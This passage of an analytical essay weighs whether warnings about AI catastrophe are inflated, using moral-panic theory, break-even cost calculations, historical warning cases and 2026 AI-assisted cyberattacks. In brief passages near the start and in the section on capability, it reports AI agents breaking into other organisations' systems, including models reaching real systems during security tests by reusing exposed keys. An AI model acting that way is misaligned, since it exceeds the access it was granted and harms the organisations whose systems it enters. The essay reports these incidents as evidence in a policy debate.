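Luccioni and LaCroix also object that calling the agents "rogue" presented the Hugging Face incident as a quirk of the machine rather than a corporate security failure. The objection is partly fair, since OpenAI was responsible for containing its agents, but a security failure doesn't rule out misalignment.

### Does "panic" assume what it should prove?

Calling a reaction a panic presupposes that it is excessive, an objection Garland makes to the whole field. Every analysis of a moral panic begins with a claim of disproportion, which is hard to settle when the danger is a possible future event rather than damage that can be counted. People also tend to apply the label according to their sympathies. After September 11, several leading scholars of moral panics declined to call the reaction one, although they agreed that it matched their model in most respects.

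The scholar Philip Jenkins had spent a decade arguing that various social menaces were exaggerated when he set out to show the same about child pornography on the internet. He instead found a great deal of it, much of it worse than he had imagined, and wrote a book calling for more concern.

Goode has defended the concept of moral panic with the example of LSD. He argues that, whatever the drug's real dangers, researchers can document bogus claims, sensational anecdotes and a rush to judgment in the alarm about it. He and Ben-Yehuda had also suggested signs of disproportion that don't depend on the critic's taste. For example, campaigners may cite false figures, or attention may rise sharply when the danger has not changed.

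These signs give a mixed result for AI. Some coverage exaggerated, as when Axios gave an earlier date for Hubinger's 10% than he did. But attention rose in 2026 after AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems, which was a real change in the evidence. Neither sign helps much in judging the claim that a future system could kill everyone, because nobody can yet measure that danger and compare it with the fear.

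Cohen later wrote about denial, in which people react too little to something terrible. Garland observes that sociologists therefore have names for too much alarm and too little, but none for the right amount. A critic who calls an AI warning a panic assumes some right amount of alarm and should say what it is.

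## Testing whether the proposed response is proportionate

Break-even analysis is one way to judge how much alarm is warranted. It uses the cost of a protective measure to work out how likely a disaster must be for the measure to be worth taking. This suits AI warnings because a reader only needs to judge whether the chance of disaster is above or below that threshold, without knowing the exact chance.

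### A trillion dollars against terrorism

John Mueller, a political scientist, and Mark Stewart, a civil engineer, used this method to judge American spending on counterterrorism. In *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security*, Mueller and Stewart (2011) calculated that domestic security had cost the country over $1 trillion extra in the decade after September 11, including indirect costs such as airport delays. To find out whether the money was well spent, they used a simple formula:

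benefit = probability of a successful attack × losses from the attack × share of risk removed

The probability is what it would be without the extra spending. By 2009, federal, state and local governments were spending about $75 billion a year more than in 2001. Mueller and Stewart assumed older security measures and a more watchful public already removed half of the risk, and the new spending removed another 45%. They thought 45% was far too generous, but used it so that any error would favour the spending.

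They then worked out how many attacks the money would have to prevent. A car bomb that failed to go off in Times Square in 2010 might have caused up to $100 million in damage. For attacks of that size:

$75 billion ÷ ($100 million × 0.45) ≈ 1,667 attacks a year

That is more than four a day. Larger attacks give lower figures:

| Losses from each attack | Example | Attacks the spending would have to prevent |
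|---|---|---|
| $100 million | A successful Times Square bomb | 1,667 a year |
| $1 billion | | 167 a year |
| $5 billion | The London bombings of July 2005 | 33 a year |
| $200 billion | September 11 | About 1 a year |
| $5 trillion | A nuclear bomb at Grand Central Terminal in New York | 1 every 30 years |

Some people might believe the last row. Mueller and Stewart replied that anyone so worried about a nuclear bomb should pay for measures against nuclear terrorism rather than for general protection. Likewise, a fear of extinction from AI justifies only measures that would make extinction less likely.

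The Department of Homeland Security had rarely made such calculations. Mueller and Stewart found only one published estimate of how much a measure reduced risk. The department often scored possible targets by adding up to 80 points for vulnerability and consequences and up to 20 for the likelihood of an attack. A target that nobody would ever attack could therefore score 80 out of 100, whereas multiplying by the likelihood would have given it a score of zero.

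### How much risk people accept

A second yardstick is the risk that regulators already tolerate. In *Terror, Security, and Money*, Mueller and Stewart (2011) reviewed decisions about nuclear plants, pollution and workplace chemicals in several countries, and found rough agreement on a person's yearly risk of death:

- Above 1 in 10,000, or perhaps 1 in 100,000, regulators consider a risk unacceptable and require strenuous efforts to reduce it.
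- Between that level and 1 in a million, they tolerate a risk if the benefits outweigh it.
- Below 1 in a million, they accept it and ask only for cheap improvements.

An American's yearly risk of dying in a terrorist attack was about 1 in 3.5 million between 1970 and 2007, compared with 1 in 8,200 for traffic accidents and 1 in 950,000 for drowning in a bathtub. Terrorism deaths would have needed to rise 35-fold for the risk to reach 1 in 100,000.

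Critics objected most to the bathtub comparison. Anderson (2017), in *The Bathtub Fallacy and Risks of Terrorism*, endorsed three objections by the journalist Justin Fox: terrorism threatens public order as well as lives, people benefit from bathtubs but not from terrorists, and averages are misleading when a few rare events cause most of the damage. Bathtub deaths hardly change from year to year, but one attack can kill thousands. Byman, in *A Corrective That Goes Too Far?*, added that people reasonably react more strongly to deliberate killing than to accidents. Others said that terrorism kills few people because security measures work.

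Mueller and Stewart, in *Terrorism and Bathtubs*, answered the last point by looking at 124 Islamist plots in the United States since 2001. The authorities had stopped 97 of them, and most of those were the work of inept amateurs. Mueller and Stewart guessed that without those arrests the yearly death toll might have risen from 6 to 12 or 18. They added that people can analyse rare events sensibly, as they do with tornadoes, whose death toll also varies as much as twentyfold from year to year.

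The tornado reply is weak because a nuclear bomb could kill a million people and no tornado could. But the objection about averages applies mainly to the bathtub comparison. The break-even table includes a row for a nuclear bomb, so a reader who worries about rare catastrophes can decide whether one such attack every 30 years is believable.

### A break-even test for AI

Rearranging the formula gives the lowest probability at which a measure pays for itself:

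minimum probability = cost ÷ (loss × share of risk removed)

Suppose AI could kill everyone in the United States. American agencies value a life at roughly $10 million when they write safety rules, so 330 million lives are worth $3,300 trillion. Suppose a safety programme costs $10 billion a year and removes 1% of the risk. These inputs are illustrative, and nobody has measured the 1%.

$10 billion ÷ ($3,300 trillion × 0.01) ≈ 0.03% a year

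The programme would be worth its cost if the yearly chance of extinction were above about 1 in 3,300. A measure costing $300 billion a year, about 1% of American output, would need a chance of about 0.9% a year. The answer depends just as much on how well the measure works:

| Yearly cost | Removes 0.1% of the risk | Removes 1% | Removes 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 0.03% | 0.003% | 0.0003% |
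| $10 billion | 0.3% | 0.03% | 0.003% |
| $300 billion | 9% | 0.9% | 0.09% |

We can compare these figures with the forecasts of catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070. Spread evenly over the years, Carlsmith's estimate of more than 10% comes to at least 0.2% a year. The superforecasters' estimate of 0.2%, from multiplying the six premises, comes to about 0.004% a year, and their estimate of 1%, from judging the whole scenario, comes to about 0.02%. If the measures remove 1% of the risk, Carlsmith's estimate easily justifies the $10 billion programme but not necessarily the $300 billion one. The superforecasters' estimates justify neither, though the higher one comes close to justifying the cheaper programme. The comparison is rough because the risk will vary from year to year and an existential catastrophe might not kill everyone.

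Many regulators would nevertheless consider even 0.004% a year, or 1 in 25,000, unacceptable if it were a known risk of death. So a forecaster sceptical enough to reject the $10 billion programme may still be estimating a risk higher than a nuclear plant would be allowed to impose on its neighbours. These judgements are compatible, because a risk can be too high to accept even when a particular measure would reduce it too little to be worth the money.

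The test also works for smaller disasters. Amodei warned of a botnet that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If the loss were $300 billion and a $10 billion programme removed 10% of the risk, the programme would break even if the chance of such an attack were 33% a year. A $1 billion programme that worked equally well would break even at 3.3%.

### What economists would spend

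*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) starts with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up nearly 4% of its output to limit a disease that killed about 0.3% of those at risk. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, admits that nobody knows whether 4% was the right amount. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's output per head.

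In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Carl Shulman and the philosopher Elliott Thornley ask a similar question about several dangers together. They propose a $400 billion set of measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters, with up to $10 billion going to AI. Neither paper's argument depends on counting future generations.

| | Jones's main case | Shulman and Thornley's cautious case |
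|---|---|---|
| Danger | AI causes human extinction | A catastrophe kills at least 5 billion people |
| Risk without new spending | 1%, faced once in about ten years | About 1.85% over a decade |
| Value of an American life | $10 million | $7 million |
| Effect of spending | Can remove at most half the risk; a full year's GDP would remove half of that part | Lowers the risk by 0.1 percentage points |
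| Result | Spend 15.8% of GDP a year | $400 billion buys benefits worth $646 billion |

Jones also ran his model 10 million times with different assumptions. The best amount to spend on reducing the risk averaged 8.1% of GDP a year, and it was at least 1% in 65% of runs. It was zero in a third of runs, either because the risk was tiny or because spending hardly reduced it. Jones told Gilson (2026), who interviewed him for Stanford's business school, that the right amount is "way bigger than anything we're spending now".

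Jones's spending estimates look too high, even on his own assumptions. In his main case, ten years of spending totals about 1.6 years of GDP and lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. He values a life at about 180 years of consumption, which the model treats as equal to GDP, so that reduction is worth only about 0.6 years of GDP. The equations in the March 2025 version appear to count only one year of spending but the effect of all ten.

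The break-even formula gives a more cautious answer. On Jones's assumptions, spending 1% of one year's GDP would remove about 0.35% of the total risk:

0.01 years of GDP ÷ (180 years × 0.0035) ≈ 1.6%

The one-time risk would therefore have to be about 1.6%, rather than Jones's 1%, for any spending to be worthwhile. Someone who expects a 5% risk within the decade could still justify a large programme. But Jones's claim that 1% of GDP is a safe minimum, repeated in the abstract of the published chapter, requires either a higher risk or more effective spending than he assumes in his main case.

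Shulman and Thornley calculate that lowering the risk by 0.1 percentage points would save about 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million each, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion, or $646 billion when discounted at 7% a year over ten years. With the figures they consider more realistic, including a risk reduction of 0.5 percentage points, the benefits are over 20 times the cost.

The weak point is the 0.1 percentage point reduction in risk, which they assume rather than measure. They defend it by asking readers to imagine many versions of our world and accept that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least 1 in 1,000 of them. For pandemics they have better evidence, because outbreaks as bad as Covid-19 happen about once a century and preventing some of those would be worth the money by itself. They have no comparable evidence for AI. On their cautious assumptions, the $10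 billion for AI would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of catastrophe by about 1 in 65,000, which is a low bar but too small a change for anyone to detect.

In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) calculate that society should give up at least 10% of its consumption every year to avoid extinction, even if the risk is as low as 1%. But they compare risky AI with AI that is certain to be safe, so they assume that the money would remove the danger completely, which no AI company or regulator can offer.

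### Research, testing and a pause

People who accept the same estimate of the danger can still disagree about what to do, because the measures differ greatly in cost. The inputs in this table are also illustrative:

| Measure | Assumed cost | Share of risk removed | Minimum chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| More safety research | $10 billion a year | 1% | 0.03% a year |
| Mandatory testing | $1 billion a year | 1% | 0.003% a year |
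| A one-year pause | $6 trillion in total | 10% | 1.8%, faced once |

**Safety research** has had little funding. DT Next's *Future-proofing*, a reprinted New York Times column, cites software engineer Stephen McAleese's estimate that the world spent a little over $100 million on reducing existential risk from AI in 2024. He used grant databases, so he probably missed much of what AI companies spend on the safety of their own models. Spending has probably grown since then, as a recent grant to Redwood Research was worth over a third of the 2024 total.

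Still, $10 billion would be about 100 times McAleese's figure. The first extra millions would probably achieve more than the last, because researchers can start with the most promising projects and the number of people who can do the work is limited. DT Next notes that Jones doesn't explain how anyone would spend $300 billion. An advocate who asks for a specific sum should be able to explain what it would pay for.

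The case for **mandatory testing** depends least on predictions of extinction. If testing cost $1 billion a year and removed 10% of the risk of Amodei's botnet, the 3.3% break-even chance would be enough to justify it. Its effectiveness is also easier to check, because evaluators can plant known faults in a model and count how many the tests find. Delay may cost more than the tests themselves. If a rule held back every new model for three months, the total cost would be far more than $1 billion.

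**A pause** is by far the most expensive of the three, and most of its cost comes from delaying AI's benefits. Suppose a one-year pause lowered American output by 1% for ten years. That would cost about $3 trillion. Suppose also that advanced AI would eventually prevent a tenth of the roughly 3 million deaths in the United States each year. Delaying that by a year would mean 300,000 more deaths. Anyone who counts each death AI might cause as a $10 million loss should count these deaths the same way, which adds another $3 trillion.

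With those figures, a pause that removed 10% of the risk would be worthwhile if the chance of extinction were above 1.8%. If it removed only 1%, the chance would have to be above 18%. How much risk the pause removes depends on what people do during the year. Researchers might solve an important problem, or companies in other countries might catch up while the danger stays the same.

The legal scholar John McGinnis thinks this kind of reasoning counts against any regulation. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) quotes his view that rules "will get in the way of continued progress in AI that delivers extraordinary benefits". He is right to count those benefits, but his objection is much stronger against a long pause than against testing. Even a pause in training new models would let people keep using the existing ones, so they would lose fewer benefits than under a ban on using AI.

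How much people lose from a delay depends on how much of the progress needs more advanced AI. In an earlier paper, Jones found that fairly large risks could be worth taking if AI made people live longer. The forum post *‘The AI Dilemma’: An Extension for EAs* adds a pause to his model and allows the economy to grow without advanced AI. This weakens the case for accepting a high risk, because people would still get richer while they waited.

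### Where the method breaks down

Mueller and Stewart could check their probabilities against decades of attacks and against insurance prices. In 2009, the typical premium for terrorism cover on a $303 million property was $9,541 a year, which implies that insurers put the yearly chance of losing it below 1 in 30,000. There is no record of past cases for human extinction, and there never can be, because nobody would survive to learn from it.

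Expert guesses are a poor replacement. In 2004, the Harvard scholar Graham Allison judged a nuclear terrorist attack on America within a decade "more likely than not". In 2007, the physicist Richard Garwin put the chance of a nuclear explosion in an American or European city at 20% a year, which works out at 91% over eleven years. Neither attack happened. These forecasts are a reason to be careful with confident estimates of AI catastrophe too, though a probability can't be proved wrong by one event failing to happen.

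A record of little harm is also less reassuring for AI than for terrorism. Mueller and Stewart argued that terrorists' weapons and methods had hardly changed since 2001, so past attacks were a fair guide to future ones. AI models change every few months, so the absence of a catastrophe with the models of 2024 is weak evidence that models that can break into other companies' networks are safe.

According to *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Cass Sunstein thinks "a large margin of safety makes a great deal of sense" when nobody can put a probability on a catastrophe, but he still wants regulators to choose the cheapest way of achieving their aim. That rule is sensible for AI, but it leaves the size of the margin open. Without some limit on the margin, the rule could become another version of Cheney's one percent doctrine.

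Not knowing how well a measure works is an even bigger problem. Mueller and Stewart didn't know how much risk the new spending removed either, but they could assume a figure that favoured the other side and still reach their conclusion. AI safety advocates can do the same by assuming that their measure works badly. If the measure still seems justified, the case for it is strong. They should also consider whether it could make things worse, for example by letting a less careful developer take the lead. If it adds to the risk, even a very high probability of disaster can't justify it.

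The size of the loss can also make the test meaningless. If we include the 10^16 future lives in Bostrom's argument, at $10 million each, spending all of America's GDP, about $31 trillion, every year to remove 1% of the risk would break even if the chance of catastrophe were about 1 in 32 million. Almost any measure would pass, including one that ruined everyone now alive. Shulman and Thornley reject this approach for governments because voters would never accept it, and they show that counting only present people can still justify spending more than governments do today.

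Even if we count only Americans alive now, the loss would be $3,300 trillion, more than 100 times the country's yearly output. The figure of $10 million per life comes from what people will pay to avoid small risks, such as a 1-in-10,000 chance of death. Nobody knows whether it still makes sense when the whole population could die at once.

For that reason, a measure should also be compared with other ways of saving lives. Mueller and Stewart cite an expert group's estimate that $2 billion spent on vaccines and nutrition could save over 1.5 million people. Suppose that the yearly chance of extinction from AI is 0.1% and that a $10 billion programme removes 1% of that risk. The programme easily passes the break-even test, and it saves an average of 80,000 lives a year out of 8 billion. The same money might save millions through vaccines and food, at least until the cheapest opportunities ran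 out. An advocate who prefers the AI programme would have to argue that the risk is much higher, that the programme works much better, or that the survival of humanity matters beyond the number of people alive today.

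## Counting the cost of dismissing a true warning

Most research on threat inflation is about false alarms. In *Simplicity and Spook* (2005), John Mueller argued that exaggerating foreign threats had been common since at least 1945. In a comment for Cato Unbound (2006), he said his next book, *Overblown*, would also examine threats that hindsight had shown to be inflated. The Cato Institute has offered a free book to anyone who sends it a usable example of threat inflation. It also welcomes comments that deserve praise, but it doesn't ask for examples of people wrongly playing down a danger.

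People who know only cases of exaggerated warnings may recognise the signs, but they can't tell how often the same signs appear in warnings that turn out to be true. They will sometimes dismiss a real danger, which can do far more harm than taking an unnecessary precaution.

### Underbalancing

Realists expect a threatened state to "balance", which means building up its forces or finding allies. In *Unanswered Threats*, Schweller (2004) studied states that didn't. He called it underbalancing when a state fails to recognise a dangerous threat, chooses not to react, or responds in "paltry and imprudent ways". Successful threat inflation can lead to the opposite mistake, overbalancing, in which a state treats a harmless one as an aggressor.

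Schweller looked for the causes in domestic politics. Leaders may disagree about whether there is a threat, or split into factions that won't work together. Society may be just as divided, or the government may be too weak to raise the money and soldiers it needs.

American politicians are divided over AI, so by Schweller's reasoning we should expect a weak response even if the danger is real. The lack of a major federal law on AI safety is therefore poor evidence that the danger is small. But we can't call the weak response underbalancing until we know the threat is real. E-International Relations' *Review* of Schweller's 2006 book similarly objects that underbalancing is easy to diagnose in hindsight. Schweller admitted that without hindsight it is "a very tricky business to infer intentions from behavior".

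### German rearmament in the 1930s

In November 1934, Winston Churchill, then out of office, told the House of Commons that Britain's defences were no longer adequate. Stanley Baldwin, a senior minister who soon became prime minister, replied that most accounts of Germany's secret air force were greatly exaggerated. According to a newspaper report of the debate, *Britain Must Not Lag*, he thought Germany was unlikely to equal Britain in the air for two years.

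Four months later, Hitler told the foreign secretary, Sir John Simon, that Germany had already caught up, as Simon confirmed to Parliament (Hansard, 1935). In May, Baldwin stood by his figure for German strength the previous November, which was roughly right. But *British Decision*, another newspaper report, says he called his estimate of the future "completely wrong".

The people giving the warnings made mistakes too. Hitler was boasting, and Churchill went further in a speech of 2 May, calling German ascendancy in the air "already a fact" (International Churchill Society, 1935). In *The Ultimate Enemy*, a history of British intelligence in these years, Wark found that the agencies first badly underestimated German rearmament and later wildly overestimated it. By 1938, an exaggerated fear of German bombing had become one reason for giving in to Hitler over Czechoslovakia. Overstating an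 enemy's strength can therefore also lead a country to do too little.

Bad estimates were only part of the problem. E-International Relations' *Unanswered Threats*, a second review of Schweller's book, explains that British leaders put stability at home ahead of rearmament. Voters wanted money for social programmes during the Depression. The government strengthened its air defences as a half measure and avoided new alliances on the continent. War came in 1939, though nobody knows whether faster rearmament would have deterred Hitler.

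### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and then secretly expanded its programme. In April 1979, anthrax killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk. American officials suspected an accident at a military laboratory there, but the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat.

Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist and respected opponent of biological weapons, found the Soviet explanation plausible. He had good reasons, since infected meat can cause anthrax and Soviet doctors described the cases in detail. The American government had also damaged its credibility by accusing the Soviets in 1981 of supplying a toxic "yellow rain" for use in Southeast Asia. Meselson and other scientists found that the samples were mostly bee droppings.

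The suspicion about Sverdlovsk was correct. In 1989, a senior Soviet scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain and described a programme much larger than Western governments had realised. Meselson later led a team to Sverdlovsk, which reported in 1994 that most of the victims had been in a narrow zone downwind of the military site. By then, the Soviet Union had spent well over a decade developing weapons from diseases such as plague and smallpox. Nobody is known to have died from their use in war, so the main consequences of the mistake were years of reduced pressure on the Soviet government and a risk that happened not to end in disaster.

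The Sverdlovsk case partly vindicates people who suspect that a secretive rival is hiding something. But those who suspected an accident there could point to dozens of deaths near a military laboratory, whereas Team B had no such evidence for the submarine-detection system it thought the Soviets might have.

### Covid-19 in early 2020

Police in Wuhan reprimanded the doctor Li Wenliang in early January 2020 for warning colleagues about a new illness. On January 14, the World Health Organization repeated a preliminary Chinese finding of no clear evidence that the virus was spreading between people. In late February, an American health official, Nancy Messonnier, warned that the virus would spread in the United States. President Trump said the next day that the number of cases would soon be close to zero.

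Many commentators said that flu was a bigger danger than COVID-19. Cass Sunstein, a scholar of probability neglect, wrote in a Bloomberg column on February 28, 2020, that this bias had made many people more frightened than they had reason to be, but he changed his mind within a month.

The sceptics could point to the numbers, because the United States had found only about 60 cases. But a disease that doubles every three days grows about a thousandfold in a month:

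60 × 2^10 ≈ 61,000

By the end of March, the country had reported more than 180,000 cases, partly because early testing had missed many infections. The World Health Organization later estimated that the pandemic had caused about 15 million deaths worldwide by the end of 2021. Sunstein's theory wasn't wrong, but calling a fear excessive requires a good estimate of the probability, and the number of known cases in February didn't provide one.

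### American warnings before the invasion of Ukraine

From late 2021, American officials warned that Russia was preparing to invade Ukraine. In early February 2022, a State Department spokesman said that Russia planned to fake an attack as a pretext. Matt Lee, an Associated Press reporter, asked for evidence and reminded him of the weapons that Iraq turned out not to have.

French and German officials also doubted that a full invasion was coming. France's top general said afterwards that French intelligence services had thought an invasion would be too damaging for Russia. An interviewer in The Diplomat's *Micah Zenko on the Dangers of the US Threat Industrial Complex* (2019) had already complained of "threat deflation" in allied countries, citing Germany's view of Russia. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, asked Western leaders not to cause panic, partly because panic was hurting his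 country's economy.

Russia invaded on February 24. Ukraine had mobilised late, and the head of Germany's foreign intelligence service was in Kyiv and had to leave by road. The Americans had been right about Russia's intentions but had overestimated its army, and some of them had expected Kyiv to fall within days.

Lee was right to ask for evidence. The Americans had released an unusual amount of intelligence but kept its sources secret, so outsiders had to take much of it on trust. Secrecy can make a true warning hard to believe, as well as hide the weakness of a false one. The contributor to Princeton's CITP blog who answered Brito and Watkins had seen managers in the software industry discount real cyber threats because nobody could show them hard data.

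Some of these true warnings would have looked inflated by Kaufmann's markers. Churchill's claims went beyond the official estimates, and the American warnings about Ukraine went beyond what French and German experts found plausible.

### Y2K, a disputed case

Many older computers stored only the last two digits of the year, so engineers feared these machines would treat 2000 as 1900. Some people predicted failures in banks, power grids and aircraft. The United States alone spent roughly $100 billion on repairs, and very little went wrong.

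Sceptics point out that countries such as Italy prepared late, spent much less and still had few problems. Defenders of the repairs reply that engineers had been fixing systems for years before the public noticed, and that countries that spent little still benefited from software fixes that others had paid for. Some faults got through. A hospital laboratory in Sheffield, for example, miscalculated the risk of Down's syndrome for more than 150 pregnant women.

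Both sides may be partly right, since the bug was real but some of the predictions and spending were probably excessive. The quiet New Year doesn't show how serious the danger was, because it would have been quiet if the danger was small or if the repairs worked. Better evidence comes from what broke when engineers set clocks forward in tests, and from comparing similar organisations that did and didn't make repairs.

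The same problem could arise with AI. If companies slow down and no disaster follows, critics will say the warnings were false and advocates will say the slowdown worked. Companies could make this dispute easier to settle by recording the dangerous faults they find and fix before releasing a model.

### GPT-2 and the fear of misuse

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that could write convincing text, but withheld the largest version. It feared people would use the model for fake news, impersonation and spam.

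Many researchers laughed at OpenAI's caution about GPT-2. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (Howard, 2019) lists their complaints, including that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI was seeking publicity. A blog post found through Zeus News reports that Anima Anandkumar, a prominent AI researcher, accused the company of using the danger as clickbait. The Next Web's *Who's afraid of OpenAI's big bad text generator* quotes another researcher, who complained that journalists got to see the large model but no researchers he knew of had. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recalls that people who worked on AI policy mostly welcomed the caution, even though some thought this model wasn't especially risky.

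The claim that GPT-2 was nothing special now looks wrong. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* cited a test in which a program must predict the last word of a passage. The score, called perplexity, is roughly the number of equally likely words the program is choosing between. Humans score 1 or 2, GPT-2 scored 8.6, and OpenAI gave the previous best program's score as 99.

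But OpenAI's fears about GPT-2 did not come true. It released the full version in November 2019 and said it had found no strong evidence of misuse. The misuse came later, with better models. By 2025, for example, the company NewsGuard had counted more than 1,000 websites that published AI-written news with little human oversight. OpenAI was therefore wrong, or at least early, about GPT-2 but broadly right about where the technology was going.

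The press also made the warning sound stronger, turning OpenAI's "concerns about malicious applications" into headlines about an AI "too dangerous to release". The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell called one such headline overwrought, although she was impressed by GPT-2 itself.

### Forecasts that were too slow

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of AI forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that when a company leader said something would happen in six months, it usually took six to 18 months.

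| What people forecast | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard maths problems | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI can complete 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
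| AI solves a major open maths problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem | About 2054 (median AI researcher, December 2024) | September 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd's explanation of one of his own mistakes recalls the early Covid figures. When progress is exponential, a rise in a test score from 2% to 4% is as big a step as one from 10% to 20%. He had not fully appreciated this, so he underestimated small early gains.

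Forecasts of AI's wider effects have been more accurate. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now, and there hasn't been one. His forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026 may be too high.

*Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (AI Forecast Ledger, 2026) reflects less well on the optimists. The site grades the most prominent public predictions. By mid-August it had settled five and judged only one correct, the prediction that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The failed predictions include Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Five famous predictions are a tiny and unusual sample, and a forecast can miss its deadline and still come true a year later. But Todd's result depends on which forecasts he chose, and a bold prediction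 isn't reliable just because cautious ones have been too slow.

### AI-assisted cyberattacks in 2026

In June 2026, the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned that AI would transform cyberattacks and cyber defence, adding that "the timeline is not years, it is months." In September, Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers were fixing flaws at record rates, but that nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks. Officials still hadn't seen one in early November, according to *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026).

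Three weeks later, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The increase had apparently begun while the warning still looked unfounded.

The NCSC added caveats, according to *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). The attackers exploited no new weaknesses, and their tools did nothing that a typical attacker couldn't do without them. The tools mainly made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. They were also easy to detect, at least for now, and good security practice could prevent nearly everything the NCSC had seen.

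This fits one of the agency's earlier forecasts quite well. The NCSC had said that by 2027 AI would almost certainly help attackers exploit known flaws, leading to more attacks on systems without the latest security fixes. It had expected the most important development to be AI that finds and exploits flaws in code, but the attacks it described in November were more ordinary.

### Capability, harm and catastrophe

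Most of this evidence is about what AI can do, not what it will try to do. Todd's test scores show faster progress than people expected, as do the UK AI Security Institute's measurements in Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. In November 2025, the institute estimated that the length of the hacking tasks AI could complete reliably was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. Over two years, the faster rate would produce a 34-fold increase rather than an eightfold one. Two newer models then exceeded even the faster trend.

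The superforecasters' poor record on AI progress only partly discredits their low estimates of existential risk. Those estimates rested mainly on their confidence that people would contain the damage, and an AI's score on a maths test doesn't show whether people would.

GPT-2's successors and the attacks of autumn 2026 are evidence of actual misuse, but on a scale far short of catastrophe. The attacks make part of Amodei's botnet warning more believable, because they show that AI agents can attack many targets cheaply. But people directed them, whereas he feared a swarm acting on its own. The incidents that summer, in which models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests, are closer to that fear, though most of the models got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed passwords or keys.

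The NCSC's most serious prediction, made in *Cyber chief* (2026), is of AI-powered attacks within two years on Britain's critical infrastructure, including power, water and other essential services. Such attacks could kill people, and the deadline lets others check the prediction. Even if it comes true, it will be much better evidence about AI misuse than about the risk of extinction.

### How reliable are the markers?

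The markers of threat inflation could mislead even a careful reader. Suppose that 20 of 100 warnings are true and 80 are inflated, and that at least one marker appears in 80% of the inflated warnings but also in 40% of the true ones, perhaps because frightened people argue badly even when they are right.

| | True | Inflated | Total | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marker present | 8 | 64 | 72 | 11% |
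| No marker | 12 | 16 | 28 | 43% |
| All warnings | 20 | 80 | 100 | 20% |

The markers are useful here, because a warning without one is about four times as likely to be true as a warning with one. But someone who ignored all 72 marked warnings, following Kaufmann's rule that a single marker is enough, would miss 8 of the 20 real dangers. The unmarked warnings can't all be trusted either, because more than half of them are false.

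Whether to act on a marked warning depends on the stakes. Responding to all 72 would help in only 8 cases. If a response prevents the whole loss when the danger is real, responding to all of them would still be worthwhile as long as each loss was more than nine times the cost of each response. That condition is easy to meet for a cheap precaution against a pandemic and hard to meet for a war. A marker is a good reason to demand better evidence before an expensive response, but not to ignore the warning.

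### Choosing cases by their outcome

In the example, a historian who studied only the 80 inflated warnings would find markers in 64 of them and might conclude that a marked warning is almost certainly false. But the chance that a marked warning is true also depends on how often markers appear in true warnings, which the historian hasn't studied. If markers appeared in 10% of true warnings, a marked warning would be true 3% of the time. If they appeared in 80%, it would be true 20% of the time, the same as any other warning.

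Collecting only warnings that people wrongly ignored makes warnings look more reliable than they are. Churchill's warnings are famous because he was right, and hardly anyone remembers the politicians who warned of wars that never came. An advocate who compares every sceptic of AI risk with Baldwin is choosing cases by their outcome, just like a critic who compares every warning with Iraq.

A fairer study would choose the warnings before anyone knew how they turned out. Researchers could take every danger in one year's official threat assessments, record which markers each warning showed, and check ten years later which dangers were real. They would also need a list of disasters that nobody warned about, because a disaster can surprise a government that never dismissed a warning.

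Even this method would fail for human extinction, because a list of past extinction warnings can contain only ones that haven't come true. But researchers can check warnings about smaller disasters, such as attacks on power grids or a botnet that takes over much of the internet, and could start recording those warnings now.
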